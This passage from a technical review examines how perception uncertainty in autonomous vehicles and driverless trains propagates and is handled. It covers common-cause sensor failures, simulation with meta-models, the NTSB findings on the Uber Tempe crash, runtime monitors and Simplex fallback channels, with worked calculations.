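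The argument for redundancy is that different methods rarely fail together. In preliminary tests by Delić and colleagues, combining two networks with different designs gave an average precision of 82.5%, compared with 77.5% for the better network alone, while the share of ordinary pixels flagged stayed at 3.4%. But both networks use the same camera image, as do the road and depth models of Varghese and colleagues, so glare or darkness can make the models in either system fail together. Adding a lidar, which measures depth independently of the camera, would test the argument much better than either experiment.

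The evidence is strongest for pretrained models. Delić and colleagues computed the same density score from two versions of one network. With features learned from labeled photographs, average precision was 52% and the detector flagged 18% of ordinary pixels. With DINOv3 features, the figures were 69% and 8%. SAFe's false-alarm rates were also stable after training on a different dataset, although its average precision for anomalies fell by almost half. Broad pretraining therefore probably reduces the gap but does not eliminate it.

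Pretraining helps by producing the kind of features the theorems assume, in which novel objects lie far from ordinary ones. Nobody can guarantee this separation for an object that does not exist yet. The benchmarks use animals, boxes and odd vehicles. These are not in the list of classes, but most of them probably appear in the vast collection of images used for pretraining, so the results may overstate how well SAFe would detect a new kind of object, as scooters once were.

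SAFe is also far too slow for driving. It takes 7.7 seconds per image on a professional graphics card, in which time a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 100 meters. SAM 3 accounts for three quarters of this time, but the density score alone would still take almost two seconds. In tests on small objects lying in the road, removing SAM 3 lowered average precision from 81% to 60%, though it also reduced the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flagged from 11% to 2.5%. A manufacturer could still use the method to search its fleet's recordings for objects that belong on the list of classes.

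## Carrying uncertainty through the whole perception chain

A detector can report well-calibrated uncertainty and still tell engineers little about how safe the car is, because later components may shrink its errors or enlarge them. Suppose the software estimates a pedestrian's distance from the height of the detector's box. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the software assumes that people are 1.7 meters tall, it calculates

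distance in meters = 1,700 / height of the box in pixels.

A pedestrian 20 meters away is 85 pixels tall in the image, and one 80 meters away is about 21. A one-pixel error in height changes the estimated distance by about 0.2 meters for the near pedestrian and almost 4 meters for the far one. The tracker then calculates speed from successive distances. If box heights have a standard deviation of one pixel, two distances measured half a second apart give a speed with a standard deviation of 0.7 meters per second for the near pedestrian and over 10 for the far one.

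The tracker can average over many frames to reduce random pixel errors, which partly cancel out, but averaging does not reduce an error that is the same in every frame. For example, a 1.2-meter-tall child 20 meters away fills 60 pixels, as would a 1.7-meter-tall adult about 28 meters away. Software that assumes an adult's height therefore places the child at 28 meters every time. Engineers need to know how large an error is, whether it repeats, and what later components do with it.

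*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (2024) argues that a component's uncertainty measure is meaningful only in relation to how well the rest of the system uses it. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) make a similar case against standard detection scores. Average precision counts a parked car behind a fence as much as a car on a collision course, and it ignores whether misses are scattered or consecutive. Even a safety-aware score would not suit every planner, since one may handle ghost objects well and wrong classes badly, while another does the opposite.

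### Sensors that fail together

Suppose a car's camera and lidar each miss 1% of objects, and its perception system detects an object if either sensor does. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same object with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as thick fog, that blinds both at once. The shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and each sensor misses another 0.009 for reasons of its own. The probability that both miss is then

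0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108,

or once in 925 cases, about eleven times as often. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. Each sensor still misses exactly 1% of objects, so separate tests of the camera and the lidar cannot reveal the difference.

| Sensors | Objects that all of them miss, if misses are independent | Objects that all of them miss, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
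| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A third sensor hardly helps if the shared cause makes it miss the same objects. A radar that also misses 1% of objects, but for reasons unrelated to the other two sensors, would reduce the chance that every sensor misses an object from 1 in 925 to 1 in 92,500. Engineers therefore gain much more from adding a sensor with different weaknesses than from adding another of the same kind. A camera and a lidar have less in common than the five detectors that Vassilev and colleagues tested on the same camera images, but a parked truck can still hide a pedestrian from both.

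The miss rate also depends on the fusion rule. To suppress ghost objects, designers might require both sensors to confirm an object. The car then misses every object that either sensor misses. If the misses are independent, that is 1.99% of objects, almost double the miss rate of a single sensor.

In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues (2023) derive bounds on the risk of misjudging any condition that combines several classifications with "and", "or" and "not", such as "the crossing is empty and the light is green". They prove that this risk can be considerably lower than the risk of a single misclassification. Their product formulas assume that, given what is really there, a mistake about one item does not make a mistake about another more likely, an assumption that fails in fog.

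### Misses that last

Misses can also depend on one another over time. Suppose a camera system runs at ten frames per second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in all ten frames of a given second is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

Real misses tend to persist, because the dark coat or the glare that caused one is still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after a miss the system has a 90% chance of missing the pedestrian again in the next frame, and that after a detection the chance of a miss is only about 0.1%. The system still misses 1% of frames in the long run, but the probability of ten misses in a row is now

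0.01 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.4%.

If a detector running at ten frames per second misses a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, a car at 30 miles per hour travels 13 meters during the gap. A tracker can easily bridge one missing frame, but it may have dropped the pedestrian from its list by the tenth. The share of frames with a miss doesn't distinguish ten scattered misses from ten consecutive ones, so testers also need to record how long the gaps last.

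### Replacing components with simple imitations

Engineers cannot drive a real car through every combination of distance, light and sensor noise to see how errors build up. Kurzidem, Saad and Schleiß (2020), in *A Systematic Approach to Analyzing Perception Architectures in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed doing the analysis on a model of the perception chain while the system is still being designed. Their method has five steps:

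1. Represent the perception system as a series of connected elements. Each element is a meta-model, a simple model that imitates the behavior of a technical component.
2. Describe the surroundings by parameters taken from a nearly static scene. The variations of these parameters define the possible input states.
3. Treat the input states as random variables inside each element, to simulate aleatory or epistemic uncertainty.
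4. Compare each element's output with its input. The difference between them is the measure of total uncertainty, and the next element receives the uncertain output as its own input.
5. Collect the input states in which uncertainty affects the function of the whole chain. These point to shortcomings in the design.

In *SafeSens* (2023), Kurzidem and colleagues build whole perception architectures from such meta-models and demonstrate the method on camera-based object detection. Each meta-model includes aleatory or epistemic uncertainty, depending on the nature of the component it approximates. For example, an engineer might treat camera noise as aleatory and a learned detector's behavior as epistemic, because people know that behavior only from samples.

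Because of this distinction, a simulation of the pedestrian example should draw a new random pixel error for every frame but keep the same body height throughout an encounter. If it drew a new height for every frame, the resulting errors would average out and the simulated car would locate the child correctly. A model of a nearly static scene also leaves out consecutive missed detections, so engineers would have to add the dependence between frames separately.

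The approach is useful only if the imitations are good. Misik (2022) built one for the YOLO detector in *Simulative Uncertainty Analysis of Camera-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis from the same research group. A model of the environment and the camera first gives the uncertainty of an object's measurement. Random forests then predict how YOLO will respond. A random forest averages many decision trees, each a series of simple questions such as whether the object is more than 40 meters away, so people can inspect what drives its predictions. Misik trained the forests on features of objects and scenes matched with YOLO's actual output.

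Misik then sampled many inputs to find which mattered most. The measurement of an object was more uncertain than the belief that the object existed, partly because YOLO tolerates image disturbances that spoil the measurement. Measurement uncertainty was highly sensitive to Gaussian noise, the random scatter in pixel values. Uncertainty about an object's existence, location and size was highly sensitive to the object's distance. In this model, a less noisy camera would therefore improve the measurement more than the detection of distant objects.

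Such rankings depend on the range over which each input varies. If the simulated objects had all stood between 20 and 25 meters away, distance would probably have mattered much less. To apply the ranking to a particular road, an engineer has to choose ranges that fit that road.

Misik considered the forests accurate reproductions of YOLO's behavior because their prediction errors were low. In *Safety Assessment*, Kurzidem, Misik and colleagues (2022) were more cautious about a similar imitation of YOLOv5. Their forests reliably predicted its confidence scores only within certain limits, and shifts in the position and size of its boxes only when the shifts were small.

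Both judgments can be right, because most boxes are nearly correct and a model that predicts only small shifts will have a low average error. But a car is in most danger when a box is far off, and a standard random forest predicts extremes poorly. It averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a shift larger than the largest one it was trained on. The method is therefore more convincing for comparing designs under ordinary conditions than for estimating how often rare, large errors occur.

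### Giving a planner imperfect perception

Piazzoni and colleagues imitate the whole perception system at once instead of one component at a time. Their perception error model takes the true list of objects *W* and returns a list with realistic errors:

model(*W*) ≈ *W* + error.

A simulator passes this list to the planner without generating artificial camera images or lidar points. To learn what realistic errors look like, Piazzoni and colleagues ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset. They compared its output with human labels for two moments per second of recording.

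The model divides the area around the car into cells of 30 degrees by 10 meters and distinguishes four levels of visibility. Each combination of cell and visibility level has its own distribution of position errors and its own probabilities of going from a detection to a miss and back, so the model can produce long gaps in detection. Because the model for the full set of sensors is trained on their fused output, it includes any shared causes of failure that occurred in the recordings.

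Piazzoni and colleagues then let Apollo's planner drive in a simulator with three different models of perception. They ran each combination 500 times and counted a distance of less than one meter as being as serious as a collision:

| Runs in which the car came within 1 meter | Front camera only | Lidar only | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses in front of the car | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
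| The car follows a slower vehicle | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both at once | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first scenario, the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two. It failed because its position errors were so large that the planner did not recognize the coming collision. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this problem. The combined scenario was safer than the one with only the pedestrian because the vehicle ahead made the car drive more slowly.

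These results apply to one camera set-up with one version of Apollo and are not evidence against cameras in general. A result of zero failures in 500 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. The model also produces no ghost objects, because it calculates errors only for objects that exist, and it can reproduce rain or darkness only if the recordings include them.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) fill the first of these gaps in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* by inserting false perceptions directly into the planner's input. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with inserted errors. Missed objects, blind regions, angular drift, ghost objects and delays all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Linear drift reduced the smallest distance to other vehicles but did not significantly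 increase those odds.

Error injection does not require a model of any particular sensor, so testers can use it on many different cars. Without such a model, the testers decide which errors occur and how often, so the method can measure how dangerous an error is once it has happened but cannot give a crash rate. To estimate risk, engineers would have to combine the results with measured error frequencies like those Piazzoni and colleagues took from recordings.

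### Comparing designs before building them

*Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty*, by Serban, Poll and Visser, models uncertainty at a coarser level, using a Bayesian network of the software's architecture. Each component's uncertainty is either low or high, and the Bayesian network gives the probability that the planner's uncertainty is high. The paper compares two designs for a camera system that detects objects, estimates depth and assigns a class to each pixel. The three tasks share a large base network in one design and have separate networks in the other.

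Serban and colleagues took the probabilities from tests on Cityscapes images. They varied how likely depth estimation was to have high stochastic uncertainty, their term for aleatory uncertainty. They report that separate networks are better up to a probability of about 0.7 and the shared network is better above it. A designer could then choose separate networks for a predictable place such as a warehouse.

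Their published probabilities do not reproduce this crossover. Working through the network with them gives the following chances that planning is highly uncertain:

| Probability that depth estimation has high stochastic uncertainty | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 14% |
| 1 | 40% | 31% |

Separate networks are better than the shared network unless all the epistemic uncertainties rise at the same time, and even then the shared network is better only above a probability of about 0.85. The recommendation for warehouses still holds, but the case for the shared network is weaker than Serban and colleagues suggest.

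In the same study, depth estimation had high stochastic uncertainty in 11% of cases with the shared network and in 44% with a separate one. Both designs used the same dataset, so the label "high stochastic uncertainty" must depend on the model and on where the engineers set the threshold for "high", not only on the street. The network that propagates uncertainty uses only each component's estimate of its own uncertainty, so if a detector is confidently wrong, its low uncertainty will reach the planner.

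### A hazard rate for driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) comes closest to providing a number that a safety authority could use. It considers freight trains that run on open tracks at up to 120 kilometers per hour with no staff on board. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. The paper sets the tolerable rate for this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in ten million hours.

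Their design combines six camera channels in three modules. Each module has one channel with conventional image processing and one with a neural network, and it reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. The calculation is short:

- Each channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.04.
- Both channels in a module miss it with probability 0.04² = 0.0016.
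- All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹.
- The train encounters an obstacle or degraded images twice a day, so the hazard rate is 2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is almost 300 times better than required. A single module would not be good enough, because its rate by the same formula is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour (Gleirscher and colleagues print 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is also far too high).

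The result depends almost entirely on the six channels failing independently. Two small changes show how much:

| Assumption | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|
| All six channels miss obstacles independently | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects all six | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10% of obstacles are hard to detect (each channel misses 31%) and 90% are easy (each misses 1%) | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
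| Tolerable rate | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

In the last of these cases, each channel still misses 4% of obstacles on average, and the channels fail independently for any given obstacle. But the hazard rate is 74 times the tolerable rate, because an obstacle that is hard for one channel to detect, perhaps a gray rock on gray gravel, is hard for all of them. The hazard rate stays within the limit only if a cause that affects all six channels accounts for no more than about one in 33,000 of each channel's misses.

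Gleirscher and colleagues address causes that could make several channels fail together. The channels have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. Fog, snow and sandstorms can still degrade all the cameras' images at once, but a channel can detect fog because successive images look the same and contain no clear shapes. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel in a module to detect such a condition and stop the train. This is plausible for a whiteout but less so for thin fog that hides only a distant obstacle.

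For the remaining misses, they propose a χ² test, a standard check for statistical dependence. Software identifies the pixels essential to each channel's decision, and the test shows whether the two channels' pixels are related. If they are, the engineers retrain or redesign the neural network.

This test probably cannot support the number. Two channels that use different pixels can both fail on a gray rock, and two good channels may use the same pixels because the obstacle is there. A direct check would count how often all six channels miss an obstacle. By the 3/*r* rule from road testing, showing that this happens in fewer than 1.2 in a million cases takes 2.5 million obstacles without such a failure. One train encountering two obstacles a day would need over 3,400 years to reach that total.

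Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a safeguard only against random hardware faults. They therefore rely on UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products, which accounts for faults caused by imperfect training. They also expect radar and lidar to reduce the risk further, which is consistent with the calculations for shared causes of failure. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) consider driverless freight and metro trains certifiable with this kind of architecture. They judge a trustworthy safety case for driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now, because existing obstacle detection is reliable enough only up to 120 kilometers per hour.

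### Is simulation the way out?

In *SafeSens*, Kurzidem and colleagues write that "simulations offer a way out" of the limits of field tests and corner cases. Engineers can simulate a child stepping in front of a car thousands of times without endangering anyone, change one condition at a time, and repeat the exact scene after every software update.

A fast simulation can still give wrong results. Suppose a simulator treats camera and lidar misses as independent and runs through 100 million objects. Its 95% confidence interval for how often both sensors miss the same object will be 0.98 to 1.02 in 10,000. If a tenth of each sensor's misses actually have a shared cause, the true rate is almost 11 in 10,000, and simulating more objects would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

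One remedy is to model the physics in more detail and feed artificial sensor data to the real perception software. The software then produces errors itself, so nobody has to list every type. But this takes a lot of computing power, and the artificial data may differ from real data in ways that matter to a neural network. Piazzoni and colleagues cite experiments by Talwar and others in which detectors trained on artificial images did poorly on real ones, and vice versa. Hoss and colleagues conclude that real-world tests remain essential for perception, because sensor hardware interacts with its surroundings in complex ways that are hard to simulate.

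Supporters of simpler models reply that realistic images are unnecessary. Piazzoni and colleagues cite Innes and Ramamoorthy's argument that a simulation can be valid for studying the car's behavior as long as the planner receives errors with the right distribution. This is sound, but it requires showing that the error distribution is right. Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the car behaves much as it would with the real perception system. They note that properly checking a model built on real data would require physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier but less convincing.

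Such checks can still take far less driving than a direct test of safety. To rule out both sensors missing one object in 925, engineers need about 2,800 independently chosen objects without a joint miss. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 takes only about 30,000 objects. The objects must come from the conditions in which the car will drive, including fog in the right proportion. The engineers also need an independent record of what was there, since an object that both sensors miss does not appear in the car's data. Piazzoni and colleagues describe work by Krajewski and others, who used drones to record the true positions of road users.

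Simulation is good at quantifying aleatory uncertainty if the probabilities in the model are right. It can calculate how scatter in pixels turns into scatter in speed, and how often that makes the car brake too late. It can also carry epistemic uncertainty through the chain if engineers repeat the whole set of runs with different plausible versions of a component, for example with miss rates of 0.5% and 2%, and report the range of results. A wide range means that the component deserves more testing. Engineers need new data from the real component to reduce their uncertainty about it, because simulation cannot do that.

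Simulation mostly cannot reveal ontological uncertainty. It can produce results its makers did not expect, such as Autoware's failure at the small roundabout, but these come from new combinations of things already in the model.

Engineers can sometimes discover a missing input by studying where a meta-model's predictions differ from the behavior of the system it imitates. Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiss did this with a random-forest model of the kind described above and found that it lacked fog density as an input. They recommend examining the inputs, the data and the model separately and ruling out possible causes one by one. Fog was an "unknown unknown" only for the meta-model. People know about fog and can measure it, so it could be considered as a possible cause. The method would not reveal a new kind of vehicle that appears in none of the recordings, because there would be no discrepancy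 to investigate.

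## Acting on uncertainty during operation

Simulation helps engineers study uncertainty before they release a car. On the road, the car itself has to respond when its perception is in doubt. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates how much depends on that response. On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives the test car's changing classifications of her:

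| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
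| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's class and earlier positions, but ignored the earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane, and that unknown objects would stay where they were.

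When the software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to keep false alarms from causing extreme maneuvers. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. The operator had been looking down toward a phone streaming a television show, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB names the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

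None of its findings concerns uncertainty estimates, so the effect of using one can only be inferred. Software that treated the class as uncertain could have kept a single track for one object that might be a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. Her sideways movement would then have been evidence against both predicted paths, and the planner could have prepared for someone crossing. The car still had time to stop 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 48 meters away and needed about 42 meters to stop within the software's own braking limits. At 1.2 seconds, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

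Uber's software could express ignorance by classifying something as an "unknown object", but this made the car less cautious because the software treated such objects as stationary. Uber's later repairs didn't require probabilities. The company kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided it. The crash is therefore a good argument for considering several possibilities at once, but a weaker argument for assigning a probability to each.

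### From slowing down to stopping

When its perception is uncertain, a car can respond in ways between continuing as normal and making an emergency stop, such as slowing down. This shortens the stopping distance and gives the sensors more time. A car that reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 26 meters to stop from 30 mph but 15 meters from 20 mph.

The car can also keep a larger distance from objects whose position is uncertain. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, enlarge each obstacle on the planner's map until it covers the true position with a chosen probability. If the position errors are normal and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters lengthwise and sideways, a 95% margin is 1.1 meters on every side. A car 2 meters wide in a 3.5-meter lane has 0.75 meters to spare on each side, so margins this large can leave it without a clear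 path.

An uncertain system can collect more images before deciding. Some trackers multiply the odds from successive images. A confidence of 70% that an object exists corresponds to odds of 2.3 to 1, so three such images give odds of almost 13 to 1. This overstates the evidence, because errors tend to persist from one image to the next. Checking with another type of sensor avoids some of these repeated errors. For example, a lidar may find empty space where the camera shows a person.

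### Monitors and uncertainty wrappers

A runtime monitor is a program that checks perception while the car drives and triggers one of these responses. It can compare a detector's uncertainty with a limit, compare the camera's output with the lidar's, or look for implausible changes over time. In Tempe, a monitor that counted changes in the object's classification could have raised an alarm well before the emergency.

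Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany developed a type of monitor called an uncertainty wrapper. It estimates a learned model's error rate from the current conditions without changing the model. Engineers group test cases by factors such as rain, darkness and object size, and calculate a cautious upper limit on the error rate in each group. During operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and returns that group's limit.

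Suppose a detector made no errors in 1,000 daylight cases and none in 50 cases of rain at night. The 95% upper limits on its error rate are 0.3% and 5.8%, so the wrapper reports higher uncertainty for rain at night because there is less evidence. The wrapper also estimates the probability that the car is still in the kind of environment that the tests covered. One way to do this is to compare recent inputs with training data, as Farhad and colleagues do. If that probability is 98%, the daylight output is correct with a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.997, or 97.7%.

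These limits are easier to explain than a neural network's own confidence, but engineers have to choose the factors in advance, as they do when they calibrate conformal prediction separately for each group.

The institute's researchers also compared architectural patterns, which are standard ways to connect an uncertainty estimate to the rest of the system. A simple pattern rejects any output above a fixed uncertainty limit and switches to a safe action. Others adjust the limit to the risk of the situation, allowing more uncertainty at low speed than at high speed. They tested the patterns on a controller that sets the distance between vehicles in a platoon, and found that taking the situation into account improved performance.

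### Planning for the worst plausible case

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) compares the same simulated cars with and without an uncertainty estimate. A car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead in 54 scenarios, which combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With learned perception, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather, and hit the other vehicle or left its lane in the remaining 45.

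The correction uses a second neural network, trained on 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states, to estimate which true states could have produced the current perception output. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. If the detector estimates that the vehicle ahead is 30 meters away but the plausible range is 22 to 34 meters, the car behaves as if the distance were 22 meters.

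The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and kept the nine already safe scenarios safe. The corrected cars took only 2.8% longer on average than cars with perfect perception. In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, Miao and colleagues found that the true state had been outside the estimated range at some point. On new data, the range contained the true state 91% of the time.

The controller also made a large difference. The correction worked in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and six with the third.

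This is good evidence that a car can be safer if it acts on an uncertainty estimate, at least in conditions like those used to train the estimator. But the study did not compare this car with one that always keeps a fixed extra margin, which might also have avoided many of the crashes, though probably with a greater loss of performance in clear weather. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for caution in general than for adjusting caution to the estimated uncertainty.

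### A simpler channel that can overrule the first

The Volvo that Uber used in Tempe came with automatic emergency braking, which was inactive while Uber's software was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection that Uber had not fully replaced. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that the two systems could run together.

Engineers can make such a second channel simple enough to verify. In a Simplex architecture, complex software drives the car until a simpler, verified program detects a danger and takes over. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a version for perception whose second channel finds obstacles in lidar data by geometry, without machine learning. It provably detects any obstacle whose height *y* at distance *x* satisfies

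*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm.

This formula also gives a maximum safe speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.2 meters. The channel then detects a 1-meter obstacle from 40 meters and a 0.4-meter obstacle from 10 meters. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the maximum speed is about 46 mph for the larger obstacle and 20 mph for the smaller one. Engineers therefore have to decide how small an obstacle the car must be able to stop for.

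Bansal and colleagues made the learned software miss a stationary obstacle and ran each design ten times per scenario in a simulator:

| | Learned software only | With a channel that brakes to a stop | With a channel that also uses lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless obstacle beside the lane: runs completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

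The basic fallback prevented every collision but also stopped the car in nine out of ten runs where the obstacle was harmless. With lane information, the car could ease off the accelerator instead of braking for obstacles in the next lane. The completed runs still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned software alone, which drove faster than the verified channel's maximum safe speed.

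The improvement depends on learned lane detection, which nobody has verified. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if only obstacle detection fails, and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. They treat the two functions as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their test, one neural network computes both from the same camera and lidar data, so heavy rain could make both fail at once. The fallback might then place a real obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that when both functions fail, the risk is higher than with the basic fallback, though no higher than with no fallback at all.

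The guarantee also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, so it would not have covered a pedestrian walking across the road in Tempe. Within these limits, the design provides protection without estimating how uncertain the learned software is, so uncertainty estimates are only one of several ways to make behavior safer.

### Large doubts that change nothing

A car that responded to every large uncertainty would often slow down unnecessarily. Its perception system may be unable to distinguish whether a distant parked vehicle is a van or a small truck, but the car can drive the same way in either case. An uncertainty of 20 centimeters about a lane edge is small but may determine whether the car can safely pass a cyclist.

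Chen and colleagues measure this difference by planning through several plausible versions of the scene. Let *J*₀ be the cost of the best plan under a cautious interpretation, and *J* the cost of the best plan in one plausible version, where cost covers things like detours and abrupt steering. The expected planning gain is

average of (*J*₀ − *J*) / *J*₀

over all the versions. If the plan costs 100 whether the parked vehicle is a van or a truck, the gain from finding out is zero. Suppose the cautious plan behind the cyclist also costs 100, but in half of the plausible versions there is room to pass at a cost of 60. The expected gain from locating the lane edge is then 20%.

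Their system, SIGMA, uses this figure to decide when a car should ask a large, slow model in the cloud for help. It sends a query only if the expected gain outweighs the cost and the answer should arrive in time. They compared it in a simulator with a car that never asks and one that asks at fixed intervals:

| Average time to finish | Never asks | Asks at fixed intervals | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
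| Four unknown stationary objects, 6 m/s | 25.9 s | 24.1 s | 22.4 s |
| No unknown objects, 3 m/s | 42.5 s | 42.3 s | 43.0 s |
| One unknown object, 3 m/s | 48.1 s | 44.0 s | 44.9 s |
| Two unknown objects, 3 m/s | 55.4 s | 47.6 s | 45.4 s |
| Crossroads with an unknown moving vehicle | Always failed | 23.4 s | 17.3 s |

In the first scenario, SIGMA sent two queries, compared with four under the fixed schedule. At the crossroads, it sent a query for help while following the unknown vehicle and then overtook it, which cut the time by 26%. With one unknown object or none, SIGMA was slightly slower than the fixed schedule.

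Chen and colleagues did not test a car that makes requests whenever its uncertainty is large, so the results do not show that relevance is a better trigger than the size of the uncertainty. Part of the advantage may also come from lucky timing. Lengthening the fixed interval from 5 to 5.5 seconds cut the first scenario's time to 23.5 seconds, which closed about a third of the gap to SIGMA's result. The success rate reportedly improved by just over 6%, or about two of the 30 runs for each setting.

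The measure's limitations for safety are more basic. It samples positions only for objects the detector has found, so a pedestrian the detector missed does not contribute to the expected gain. It also measures how much better the car could drive if the situation were less restrictive than the cautious plan assumes, but a safety monitor also needs to measure the harm if the situation is worse.

### The same estimate in different planners

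*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* used 12,452 moments of recorded driving to test how the effect of an uncertainty estimate depends on the planner. A learned model predicted how the nearest road user would move and provided two measures of uncertainty: the spread around the most likely path, and the uncertainty about which maneuver the road user would make.

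The researchers combined each measure with two planners. When uncertainty rose, one planner kept farther away from the other road user, while the other concentrated on staying in its lane. The safety score in the table is based on the smallest distance to any other road user, and the overall score also covers progress, lane position and smoothness. Both are relative to a planner that knows the future movement, and lower is better:

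| Uncertainty measure and response | Safety cost (× 100) | Overall cost (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 1.44 |
| Spread of path, keep away | 0.38 | −0.76 |
| Spread of path, keep to lane | 7.77 | −0.49 |
| Choice of maneuver, keep away | −2.63 | 2.90 |
| Choice of maneuver, keep to lane | 8.28 | −0.19 |

The same measure gave the best safety score with one planner and the worst with the other. The safest combination of measure and planner had the worst overall score, because keeping away from others made the car worse at following its lane and reaching its goal. Only one of the four combinations had better safety and overall scores than the planner that ignored uncertainty.

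If the distances are in meters, the safety scores differ by only centimeters on average, partly because many recorded moments involve no conflict. The recorded road users also could not react to the planned movement. The lane-keeping planner uses an unusual formula. At an uncertainty of σ, between 0 and 1, it multiplies the weight of avoiding collisions by σ and the weight of keeping to the lane by 1/(1 − σ). Relative to lane-keeping, collision avoidance therefore never has more than a quarter of its normal weight, and it has none when the prediction is certain. The planner's poor safety scores are a reason for designers to take care in how they use an uncertainty estimate, but they are little evidence of whether staying in lane is a sensible response to uncertainty.

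### Misleading estimates

If an estimate is wrong, a planner that relies on it may do worse than one that ignores it. The same study examined software that warns pilots about vehicles on a runway. A detector gives each possible vehicle a confidence score, and a tracker decides whether the vehicle exists. One tracker ignored the scores and counted how often the vehicle appeared. Another took each score at face value, and a third compared recent scores with how scores had behaved in earlier data:

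| Tracker | Missed vehicles | False vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores confidence | 21.7% | 4.8% |
| Takes confidence at face value | 28.6% | 3.2% |
| Compares confidence with past data | 20.4% | 7.9% |

The tracker that took confidence at face value missed the most vehicles. The more sophisticated tracker missed slightly fewer than the one that ignored confidence, but reported more vehicles that weren't there. When the researchers made the images brighter or darker, the tracker that ignored confidence kept its miss rate below 45% over the widest range of changes. These results come from 12 landing scenarios, so small differences may be due to chance.

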